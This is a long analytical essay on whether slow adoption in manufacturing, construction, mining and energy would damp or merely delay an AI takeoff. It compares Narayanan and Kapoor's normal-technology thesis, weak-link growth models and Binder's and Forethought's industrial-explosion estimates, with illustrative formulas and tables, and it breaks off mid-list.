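# Adoption Lags in Physical Industry and the Speed of AI Takeoff

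## What takeoff and adoption lags are

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability and effect. People disagree about how fast it would be. The speed matters because governments and firms could adapt to a change spread over decades in ways they could not if it took months. An *adoption lag* is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country or industry. Such lags have often been long in *physical industry* (manufacturing, construction, mining, energy and freight), where output depends on machines, buildings and materials that owners replace slowly. Slow adoption in these industries might therefore delay AI's effects, however capable AI becomes.

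The answer depends partly on how one measures takeoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes two uses of the word. The philosopher Nick Bostrom timed the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond any human, which he called slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes or days. Others, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, look at how quickly the economy's output doubles. If the gains came inside an AI company before any customer had the product, takeoff could be fast in Bostrom's sense while the output statistics had barely changed.

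The term *transformative AI* belongs with the economic measure because it defines AI by its effect. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 post by Karnofsky for the grant-making organisation now named Coefficient Giving, used it for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. The term usually means AI whose effect on the economy is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. A system that could do any job but that nobody used would not be transformative, so adoption lags directly affect when AI becomes transformative.

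AI ability is improving quickly. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), by August 2026 AI systems were producing original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. The US government had temporarily put export controls on one of Anthropic's models because of its hacking ability. AGI stands for *artificial general intelligence*, AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.

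### From invention to diffusion

Several steps separate a new AI method from a changed economy, and each can be slow for its own reasons. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish four in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models. *Product development*, which they call innovation, turns a method into something that a business or consumer can use. *Adoption* is a person, team or firm deciding to use the product. *Diffusion* is the wider social process through which adoption rises. If a technology is disruptive enough, diffusion may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law.

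People who disagree about AI are sometimes just forecasting different steps. Sarma and colleagues divide the process more coarsely, into capability, deployment and societal transformation, and point out that computer scientists tend to forecast capability while economists tend to forecast transformation. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

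Diffusion typically follows an S-shaped path, and the standard formula for it is the *logistic curve*. Let A be the share of eventual users who have adopted, t the date and m the date at which half of them have. Then

A(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where k sets the speed. The same curve has a more intuitive form: adoption grows at the rate k × A × (1 − A). Early on A is small, so there are few users for others to learn from. Late on 1 − A is small, so there are few people left to persuade. Growth is fastest in the middle. Economists often summarise the speed by the time that adoption takes to go from 10% to 90%, which for this curve is about 4.4 divided by k.

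An S-shaped adoption curve can be slow because it starts late, which shifts the whole curve to the right, or because it climbs gradually, which stretches it. Strictly speaking, an adoption lag is a late start. In everyday use, "slow adoption" covers both, but they affect growth differently.

A third kind of slowness is low *intensity of use*, which the adoption curve doesn't show because it counts users, not how much they use the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. But it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, and the estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those ranges imply that AI raised output by about a quarter in the hours when people used it, and that the overall gain was small because there were so few of those hours. If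 people had used it in half of all work hours with the same benefit, the gain would have been about 12%, even with no new users.

More recent figures follow the same pattern. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of US workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025 and that 13% used it daily. Among firms, the share using AI was 17% in a US Census Bureau survey from March 2026 and 88% in a McKinsey survey from November 2025. The two shares differ mostly because the surveys sampled different firms and asked different questions. The Census Bureau samples from all firms, nearly all of them small, and asks whether they used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. McKinsey hears mainly from large corporations and counts a company as a user if it uses AI in at least one business function.

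Even heavy use of a technology may change little if the work around it stays the same. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics," a phrase Narayanan and Kapoor quote from the economic historian Paul David. The large gains came only after owners redesigned their factories.

### Light bulb, dynamo, microscope

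How much slow adoption matters also depends on the type of technology. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), by economists at the Brookings Institution and the US Federal Reserve Board, sorts inventions by their effect on growth and uses one object to represent each type.

The light bulb raised output per hour because people could see what they were doing and had fewer accidents. As workplaces installed it, productivity grew faster than usual. Once they all had it, productivity growth returned to its old rate, but the level of productivity stayed permanently higher.

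The dynamo is their example of a *general-purpose technology*, one that firms and households across the economy adopt, that prompts further inventions, and that keeps improving. Replacing a factory's belts and shafts with wires and motors saved energy, a gain like the light bulb's. Wiring also freed owners from having to arrange machines around a central engine, which led to new factory designs, each with its own gain. Growth stays high for longer because many such gains overlap. The economists' list of past cases, adapted from earlier work by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, begins with plant domestication and writing and later includes the steam engine, electricity and the computer.

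The microscope, the printing press and the DNA sequencer are examples of an "invention of a method of invention." Such inventions make research itself more productive, so they can raise the growth rate for as long as there is research to do.

Baily and colleagues think generative AI is both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and a tool for making discoveries, like the microscope. In 2025 they called the case for a general-purpose technology "compelling", but in the 2026 journal version they call the evidence "suggestive". Of the three criteria for such a technology, they find wide adoption the hardest to show and continual improvement the easiest. They also warn that general-purpose technologies take a long time to have an effect because firms have to make many other investments to use them. The groundwork for modern computing was in place by the end of the 1940s, but the surge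 in productivity that economists attribute to information technology came some fifty years later. The eventual gain was large, but it was spread over decades, so it had a smaller effect on growth in any one decade.

### Three answers

What, then, would slow adoption do to an AI takeoff? Three answers are in circulation.

The first is *damping*, a permanent or long-lasting reduction in how fast AI changes the economy. A better model does not by itself change safety regulations or give workers new skills. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic and social effects of AI to take decades "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because the limits lie in building products and getting organisations to change.

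Others expect only *delay*, meaning that the same change starts later but runs at the same speed. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, writes about an *industrial explosion*, the accelerating growth of physical output once automated factories can build more automated factories without human labour. He writes that slow diffusion "at worst" delays this. He considers a few years of diffusion negligible compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

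The remaining answer is that AI companies *escape* the lag, because they are the first important customers for AI research labour. If AI improves AI algorithms on chips that the company already owns, and each gain speeds up the next, the result is a *software feedback loop* that needs no new factory. The work is "entirely virtual", as *The Industrial Explosion* by the research organisation Forethought puts it, so it avoids most real-world frictions. Forethought expects the corresponding loop in which robots build robots to start later and run more slowly.

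Damping and escape could both be true, with AI ability advancing quickly inside a few companies while the wider economy changes at its usual pace. Sarma and colleagues note that some people find this combination especially worrying, because outsiders would see little of what was happening. The two camps disagree about whether it would matter. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its deployment, so they don't count fast progress in the laboratory as an impact in itself. People who think a system could be dangerous before anyone sells it would still worry about that progress.

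### Damping and delay in numbers

The difference between damping and delay is easiest to see in an invented example. None of the numbers in it is a forecast.

Suppose AI eventually multiplies the economy's output by ten, as a one-time gain, and that this gain, measured in logarithms, spreads along a logistic curve. Equal steps in adoption then bring equal percentage gains, so at 50% adoption AI has multiplied output by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. AI adds ln 10 × k × A × (1 − A) to the growth rate, where A is the share of adoption completed and k sets the speed of adoption. This contribution peaks at 50% adoption, at ln 10 × k / 4, which is about 2.53 / T if T is the number of years from 10% to 90% adoption.

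With T at 40 years, the peak rate is 0.063, or growth of about 6.5% a year. With T at 10 years, it is 0.253, or about 29% a year. Output ends up ten times higher in both cases, but the slower spread damps growth, cutting its peak rate by more than three-quarters and delaying the full gain. Even so, 6.5% a year from a single source is far more than rich countries now get from all sources combined.

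Now suppose that instead of a one-off gain we have machines that build more machines, and that their number doubles every year. If it takes five years to get the first ones working, there will be 1/32 as many machines on any given date as there would have been without the delay. But their number still doubles every year, so it reaches any given level exactly five years late.

| Years | Output, 40-year spread | Output, 10-year spread | Machines, no lag | Machines, five-year lag |
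|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 3.16 | 32 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.78 | 7.94 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 15 | 2.32 | 9.72 | 32,768 | 1,024 |

*An illustration. Output is a multiple of its level without AI, starting from 10% adoption; machines are a multiple of the initial stock.*

The effect of an adoption lag depends on whether the technology being adopted can reproduce itself. If it cannot, the total gain is fixed, and slower adoption spreads it over more years, with less in each. If it can, the size of the gain is not fixed in advance, and a late start only delays it. The economists Trammell and Korinek use growth theory to reach the related conclusion that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would be enough to raise the growth rate dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not be.

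The example simplifies both cases. A general-purpose technology brings more than one wave of gains, and several overlapping S-curves can keep growth up long after the first has flattened. The five-year lag did not lower the machines' growth rate, but only because it occurred once. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, a companion to Binder's article, includes a simple model in which investing less at the outset delays the growth path without changing its long-run rate. But when the post adds a construction time for every new factory, the growth rate falls. In the example, a half-year wait before each new machine starts work would lengthen the doubling time from one year to about 1.3 years. A lag that recurs in every round slows growth even when the machines copy themselves, so it matters whether firms clear the obstacles in physical industry once or meet them again with each new plant.

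## The case that slow adoption damps the effects of AI

The fullest argument for damping is Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI will matter a great deal, since the technologies they call "normal" include electricity and the internet, which changed most of the economy. But they expect AI's effects to come slowly, because they see separate limits at each step from invention to adoption.

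### Why products improve slowly

Their main mechanism is a loop between building a product and using it. A developer releases something, users find out where it fails, the developer fixes it, and users then trust it with a little more. The loop runs more slowly when mistakes do more harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours, because losing a game against itself harmed no one. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software can handle harder roads, where the cars then collect better data. This has taken more than two decades because a mistake might kill someone, so developers could expand each round of driving only a little beyond the last.

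Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow progress wherever developers cannot easily simulate the work and errors have serious consequences. That describes much of physical industry. In these respects, running a chemical plant or a building site is more like driving than playing chess.

Unwritten knowledge slows adoption further. Much of what an organisation knows about its work exists only in its staff's habits, so a model cannot learn it by reading. Truck drivers, for example, do much that even perfect motorway-driving software would leave undone. In an account Narayanan and Kapoor quote from Karen Levy, drivers also secure loads, inspect and repair their vehicles, move around terminals while waiting for a free bay, and deal with customers and paperwork. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that the loop has to run again in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation. Firms that won't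 share sensitive data with AI companies make it even harder to learn from many places at once.

Their evidence that adoption is slow where errors do serious harm comes from a survey of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most of these systems used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. One reason for caution is that complex models fail in ways that testing misses. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own trials but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

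Suppose AI research became enormously faster, and a laboratory produced a much better model every month. On this view, companies would still have to turn each model into a product that passed trials, managers and regulators would have to come to trust it, and people would have to reorganise their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that once a machine does a task cheaply, the price of that task falls, and people shift to whatever machines can't yet do. They do not expect AI to automate a large part of the economy suddenly.

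The argument does not cover military AI, a gap its defenders rarely discuss. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave it out because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. Armed forces buy a great deal from physical industry and tolerate risks that a hospital would not, so they may adopt AI faster.

### How the thesis has changed

Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explained that by "normal" they did not mean mundane or predictable. They pointed out that chatbots had already produced effects that surprised most observers, such as the rise of AI companions. They also restated their thesis more generally, as the claim that a long causal chain runs from better AI to effects on society and that people can shape the result at each link. Many limits on AI lie outside the system, so an AI could not remove them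 by improving its own design. They wrote that anyone who shares this causal picture already accepts the thesis.

The most recent version of this argument, by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), allows for faster progress in the laboratory than earlier versions. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI capability will. They take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, and plan to test for it, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks where anyone can verify success and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. AI's recent proofs of open mathematical problems do not contradict this, because proofs are among the easiest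 kinds of work to check.

The November statement also treats bottlenecks as something people can widen. Clinical trials, for instance, may limit how fast AI-designed drugs reach patients, and Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether trials could be made faster. This is sensible research, but if bottlenecks can be widened, the length of the lag depends partly on what governments and firms choose to do. If they reformed quickly, AI could spread faster than electricity did.

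### Scarce tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor explain why AI might spread slowly. Economists argue that even if AI spread everywhere, it might add less to output than its abilities suggest.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) builds on the economist William Baumol's *cost disease*, the observation that industries whose productivity grows fast, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy while slow-improving ones expand. Growth then depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls such tasks weak links. People now have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

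The size of the effect depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, a number saying how easily one input can replace another. Below 1, the scarce input limits output. Take an invented economy with a cognitive input A, which AI supplies, and a physical input B, which covers machines, materials and manual work. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, output is

Y = 2 / (1/A + 1/B).

This is the harmonic mean of the two inputs, an average that stays close to the smaller one. In the next case, B stays at 1 while A grows.

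| Cognitive input A | Output | Share of income paid for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.333 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.818 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.980 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 0.1% |

*An illustration with B fixed at 1. The last column assumes that each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output.*

A hundredfold increase in cognition does not quite double output, and no increase can raise output above 2, because 1/A cannot fall below zero. The last column shows the cost disease, with total spending on cognition falling as it becomes more plentiful. When A is very large, output is roughly 2B, so the economy grows only as fast as its physical input. At A = 100, another tenfold rise in A adds less than 1% to output, while a 10% rise in B adds almost 10%.

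Jones and Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), derive the general ceiling. If a set of tasks accounts for a share s of the economy's costs, and machines become infinitely good at those tasks while nothing else changes, output rises by the factor

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity. With s at one half and σ at 0.5 this gives 2, as in the table. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so infinite, free software would add only about 2% at the same elasticity. For cognitive work they assume a share of one third of GDP, which is half of what the economy pays to labour. Perfect automation of all of it would then raise GDP by about 19% if σ is 0.3, their preferred value, and by 50% if σ is 0.5. At 0.75 output would more than triple.

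The result therefore depends on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates between capital and labour that range from 0.3 to 0.7, and argue that the figure between individual tasks should be lower still. They also note that the share of US business income paid to computing equipment rose to about 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to about 3%, even though computing power has grown enormously. An elasticity below 1 predicts that decline. But none of these numbers measures how well AI could substitute for physical work, which is what matters for factories and construction, and past data may be a poor guide to it.

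### Damped for how long?

The 19% is a one-off gain from automating a fixed list of tasks. The effect on growth depends on how quickly the list lengthens. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of the productivity growth that followed, even if existing machines had improved at their actual rate. To get this figure, they asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". With a lower elasticity, the estimated loss is 57%.

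They then simulate the future in a model where automation helps produce ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation across American business, growth creeps up to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% above the old trend. If instead machines throughout the economy start improving as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes in that version become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. (An infinite income is a sign that the model has left the range where it describes anything, but it does show which way the feedback runs.)

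The weak-link model can produce either damping or delay. If 5% of tasks can never be automated, output rises a long way, and then growth falls back to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. Rewiring a renovated building is one of their examples of a task that might not be automated for decades. If machines can eventually do even that work, growth still explodes, but later. In their slower simulation, the two futures look the same for the next 75 years, so growth figures alone could not distinguish them during that time.

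The model also has no adoption lag, since its firms automate a task as soon as machines are cheaper. All of the slowness comes from scarce tasks, and the friction that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would add to it. This strengthens the case for damping, because either argument could hold even if the other failed.

### The replies

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the wrong adopters, because the most aggressive users set the pace and the most cautious ones matter much less. While hospitals deliberated over sepsis software, doctors started using ChatGPT on their own. One study found that 76% of them had used it for clinical decisions. Professionals can consult a general-purpose chatbot without an installation project, much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

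This reply is strong for office work but weaker for physical industry. A machinist cannot install a robot cell unnoticed, the way a doctor can use a chatbot between patients. The AI Futures Project concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where firms must build robots and refit factories, though it thinks AI would help overcome them. Aggressive firms could still speed up adoption by building new plants and taking customers from old ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's counterexample is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo outlasted Cruise, which took more risks and lost its licence. However, this example covers only one industry, where a regulator can take cars off the road.

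The group also disputes that learning has to be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed may reflect how much data current AI requires, which could fall. This is a fair point about learning, but even an AI that learned to drive in an afternoon would have to drive a great many miles to prove that its failures were rare enough, and a system running a refinery would need a similarly long record. Better simulation might shorten that proof, but only if regulators trusted the simulator.

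The group's deepest disagreement is over who needs to adopt AI. Its scenario depends on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and it expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. AI companies already use their own models and face few outside obstacles to doing so. If that is right, slow adoption in factories would be weak evidence about the danger.

Jones, an economist, argues that weak links hold back AI's benefits because every part of a system has to work, but that for the same reason an attacker needs to break only one part. His example is someone using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Attackers also don't need a regulator's approval and can tolerate an unreliable tool. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arrive slowly because they arrive through deployment, but this argument is weaker for misuse than for accidents.

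Most critics of the weak-link model think it leaves out what is new about AI. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), writes that "there is nothing particularly 'AI' about the model". In the model, innovations raise productivity by a fixed pattern across tasks, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottleneck. They would have a strong incentive to do so, since by the numbers above a 10% gain in the physical input is worth more than ten times that effort in cognition. Coey also suggests treating AI as a stock of digital workers that investment can enlarge, which would relieve the shortage of human labour. In physical industry, digital workers would need robots before they could do the scarce work directly. Until then they could help only indirectly, by designing better machines or managing sites, and the people they displaced might move into the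 remaining tasks.

Coey (2025) argued that slow overall growth is compatible with radical change in large sectors and a much higher standard of living. Others think even the fast simulation is too slow. In the March 2026 draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper, growth is near 10% in 2040 in the fastest case. Bayesian Investor, in the July 2026 blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, gives 13% for that case but predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to come sooner.

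Another objection is that AI may not be comparable to electricity. Electric motors gave people better tools, but an AI that can do the work itself may be a different kind of technology, and earlier technologies would then be a weaker guide. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people will keep specifying and supervising what AI does, partly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to make business sense. That prediction depends on how reliable AI becomes.

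### What would count against it

Critics often complain that the normal-technology thesis is hard to refute. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers find it "almost tautological", and call it a very weak claim. Almost any future is consistent with a causal chain from capability through deployment to impact, including one in which the whole chain takes eighteen months. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the word "normal" for covering even AI that might be conscious and deserve legal rights.

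Part of the difficulty is that the original essay both forecasts and recommends. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a sympathetic reading, reduces it to one prediction, that there is no fast route to AI general enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and one choice, that people will keep supervising AI cautiously. If societies were reckless instead, AI might spread quickly, and a defender of the essay could say that its advice had been ignored.

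The claim that change takes decades would fail if a new kind of AI went from its first industrial product to routine, intensive use in most factories within five years, and worked in each plant without a long period of local adjustment. The causal chain would still hold, but the reasons for expecting it to be slow would be wrong. High benchmark scores would not show that this had happened. Narayanan and Kapoor stress this point with the example of GPT-4's reported bar-exam result, which is weak evidence of its ability to practise law.

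They also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction is closer to being settled. The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares AI with human forecasters, projects that language models will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. A clear AI lead would weaken the claim that humans are already near the limit in such tasks, but it would have little effect on the argument about slow adoption.

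Serious harm from a system that its developer had never released would be evidence against the claim that risks come from deployment. Counting internal use as deployment would preserve the claim, but it would also mean that AI companies adopt AI with almost no lag, as critics have argued.

The weak-link argument is easier to test because it is quantitative. If AI became much cheaper and spending on it still took a growing share of income on the *same* tasks, the elasticity there would be above 1 and the ceiling would disappear. A rising overall share would not be enough, since AI might be taking on more tasks. Income growth is a less precise test. If American income per person grew by 5% a year through the 2030s, that would rule out the simulation in which AI continues the old pattern of automation.

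## The case that slow adoption only delays an industrial expansion

In weak-link models, the work that people still have to do often limits output. Binder starts from the same shortage of labor and asks what would happen if factories could make workers. A firm today can buy more machines but cannot manufacture the people who run them, so a second plant is worth little to a company that can barely staff its first. Binder thinks this is why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. If robots could do any worker's job, firms could put far more of their output into new factories and the robots to staff them, and each round of building would make the next one larger.

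*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, an earlier report from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), sets out a historical version of the argument. For a long time, more output supported more people, who in turn produced more output, so growth sped up. In the late nineteenth century, families began having fewer children as they grew richer, which broke the link. Growth in the leading economies then stopped accelerating and settled at a steady rate. On this theory, robots would restore the feedback because factories could turn more output into more workers.

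### Robots that pay for themselves

Binder argues that an AI that could do every job a person can do remotely would already have mastered real-time control and spatial reasoning, so it could also operate machinery. He points out that people have done skilled physical work through remote-controlled manipulators since the late 1940s, first with radioactive material and later under the sea and in surgery. These examples support the inference that the hardware works and only the control is missing. But they come from places where a person could not go, so they are poor evidence of how cheaply or quickly such machines could wire a house.

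Robots look like a very attractive investment. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of running day and night. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, May 2025) uses less generous numbers and gets a payback time of five months. It assumes that a robot costs $100,000 and does the work of six average labourers, each paid $40,000 a year, partly because it never sleeps.

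Neither figure is a doubling time, because both value the robot's work at a human wage, which would fall as robots multiplied, and neither accounts for building new factories. Davidson and Hadshar correct for this. A robot's price today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owners spread that cost over perhaps ten years. A company that wanted to double its robots every year would have to recover the cost of new factories ten times faster, and would pay extra to build them in a hurry. With these corrections, the five-month figure rises to one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar then lower it to about a year, arguing that AI would do the office work that now makes up part of a robot's cost.

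### Input-output tables and the fastest possible growth

Binder's main estimate rests on *input-output tables* and barely uses robot prices. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. To make them, statisticians ask businesses what they buy and from whom, then add up the answers by industry. The tables show, for example, how many dollars of electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables show what buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly they wear out.

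It is easiest to see how a growth rate comes out of this with a single invented industry that makes everything, including its own machines. Suppose that for every $100 of yearly output it

- uses up $50 of its own products as materials and parts,
- spends $10 replacing worn-out equipment, and
- needs $70 of plant in place.

That leaves $40 a year. If the industry reinvests all of it, it can add $40 of plant to every $70 it has, so it grows at a rate of 40/70, or 0.57 a year. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by that rate, about 1.2 years.

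With hundreds of industries the same bookkeeping has to balance for every product at once. Let x be the list of outputs, A the materials used per dollar of output, D the replacement of worn-out equipment, B the plant that each dollar of output requires, and g the growth rate. Then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

The left side is what the economy makes, and the right side is how that output is used. John von Neumann worked out the fastest rate at which such an economy can keep expanding if it reinvests everything. At that rate, all industries grow in step, in a fixed mix very different from today's. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series of technical posts behind Binder's article, construction would rise from 4.7% of US output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Robot manufacturing would take only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. Most of the effort in an economy expanding this fast would go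 into buildings, metal and machine tools.

Binder used the 2017 US tables and kept the 398 of their 402 industries that the tables treat both as industries and as products. He assumed that robots and computers replace every worker and that nothing else about production changes, so the result does not depend on new science. He then made the assumptions less favourable one at a time.

| Assumption added at each step | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock |
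|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers cost what Binder estimates | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fuel need twice as much equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| New buildings and equipment take time to come into use | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume roughly half of what could be reinvested | 3.0 | 2.2 |

*Years for output to double, worked out from the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Each row keeps the assumptions above it.*

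The rows explain the headline claims in Binder's article that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction time is included. The article also says that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. With a similar saving rate, construction delays and more expensive mining, the technical post gives 26 months for plants that run around the clock but stop for maintenance, and about 15 months for plants that never stop. But the article understates the effect of robot costs. Binder writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth much, but in the technical post it lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 with plants running as they do now. The broad picture still holds, because even a three-year doubling time is far shorter than the decades that physical output now takes to double.

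The result is not peculiar to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser tables for 18 rich countries and found an average doubling time of 1.3 years, with Germany slowest at 1.8. (He left Ireland and the United Kingdom out of the average because their data looked wrong.)

The reliability of a table from 2017 is harder to judge. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, but that was over five years in an economy whose structure stayed roughly the same. Machinery's share of Binder's hypothetical economy is sixteen times as large as in the real one, and he assumes that every machinery plant would work like the average plant in 2017. He considers this pessimistic, because those plants were designed around people. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*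 he removes the offices and other things that firms buy only for human staff, lets short-lived machines replace durable ones, and brings back older methods that used more labour and less equipment. These changes reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months. He acknowledges that several of them rest on rough guesses, and I would put more weight on the slower figure of a year or more.

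Binder measures physical output, such as steel, electricity and machines, and does not convert it into GDP. The prices of goods that machines made in abundance would collapse, so the measured value of output could grow much more slowly than the quantity. The same takeoff might therefore look slower in GDP than in Binder's physical measures.

### Getting there from today's economy

A yearly doubling applies only once the economy has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and houses and too few machine-tool makers, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* discusses how long it would take to change that.

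The simplest version has a small automated sector that reinvests everything it makes, while the rest of the economy sends it a fixed share of GDP each year. If K is the sector's capital, g its own growth rate, Y the size of the existing economy and f the share of it that investors divert, then

K(t) = (fY / g) × (e^(gt) − 1).

Here f sets the size of the initial investment and g sets the speed of growth, so a smaller initial investment delays the expansion surprisingly little. If investors divert 13% of GDP, roughly what the United States now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they divert 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 therefore delays the doubling by only about seven years. This is the strongest form of the delay argument, because the expansion would still happen if most firms ignored the technology, as long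 as a few kept reinvesting.

Binder's fuller model tracks 71 industries and holds living standards constant. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the economy makes so little of them now. Energy grows most slowly, because it is already a large sector and power stations need a lot of capital. Even with full reinvestment, energy output cannot double in the first two years. With plausible construction times, it doubles in about four years and again about two years later. Tearing down existing buildings and machines for their parts would save a few months at most, because people are using most of them and houses are of little use in building factories.

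Early in the boom, investors would bid against everyone else for machinery and building workers, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheap, and factories might hire more people for a while. At that stage, an observer could easily mistake the boom for ordinary inflation.

This model starts when robots and AI can already replace every worker. Binder notes that investors might take time to redirect their money and that early automated building sites would be slower than later ones, but leaves both delays out. The four years therefore come on top of any adoption lag, and the model cannot be used to estimate how long that lag would be.

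### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar speed with a much shorter calculation, dividing the value that US manufacturing adds in a year by the capital it uses. Their page gives these figures as $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion, but both should be in trillions. Commerce Department figures listed by the news site Opportimes (2026) put manufacturing value added at $2,650 billion in 2022, and FRED's *Real Value Added by Industry*, a US Federal Reserve data series, puts it at $2,281 billion for the same year in 2017 prices. The capital must also be in trillions, because the technical post counts about $27 trillion of private plant and equipment in the whole economy.

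The slip doesn't affect the answer, because only the ratio of capital to annual output matters. If factories add $2.6 trillion a year and all of it becomes new factory capital, the existing $5.4 trillion stock takes about 2.1 years to reproduce. This assumes the new plant sits idle until the doubling is complete. If it starts producing at once, capital grows continuously at 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and doubles in 1.4 years.

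This estimate could be too high or too low. Davidson and Hadshar point out that it ignores the labour that went into the $2.6 trillion, but also that AI might run the plants two to four times better and that automated plants could work through the night. They settle on a year or less. However, the $5.4 trillion leaves out the capital in the mines, power stations and railways that factories depend on, which would also have to grow, and including it would lengthen the estimate. Binder's tables do include it. The two estimates are not fully independent, since Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments.

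They expect robot factories to be the middle stage of three. Before that, AI would direct human workers. People on a building site or assembly line might wear cameras and microphones, and an AI watching through them would give each person advice and coordinate the whole job. Davidson and Hadshar think this could multiply physical output about tenfold, and Forethought's summary adds that it could do so "within a few years". The tenfold figure is a product of three guesses:

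- better individual work, about 2 times,
- better-run firms, about 3 times, and
- office workers moving into manual jobs, about 2 times.

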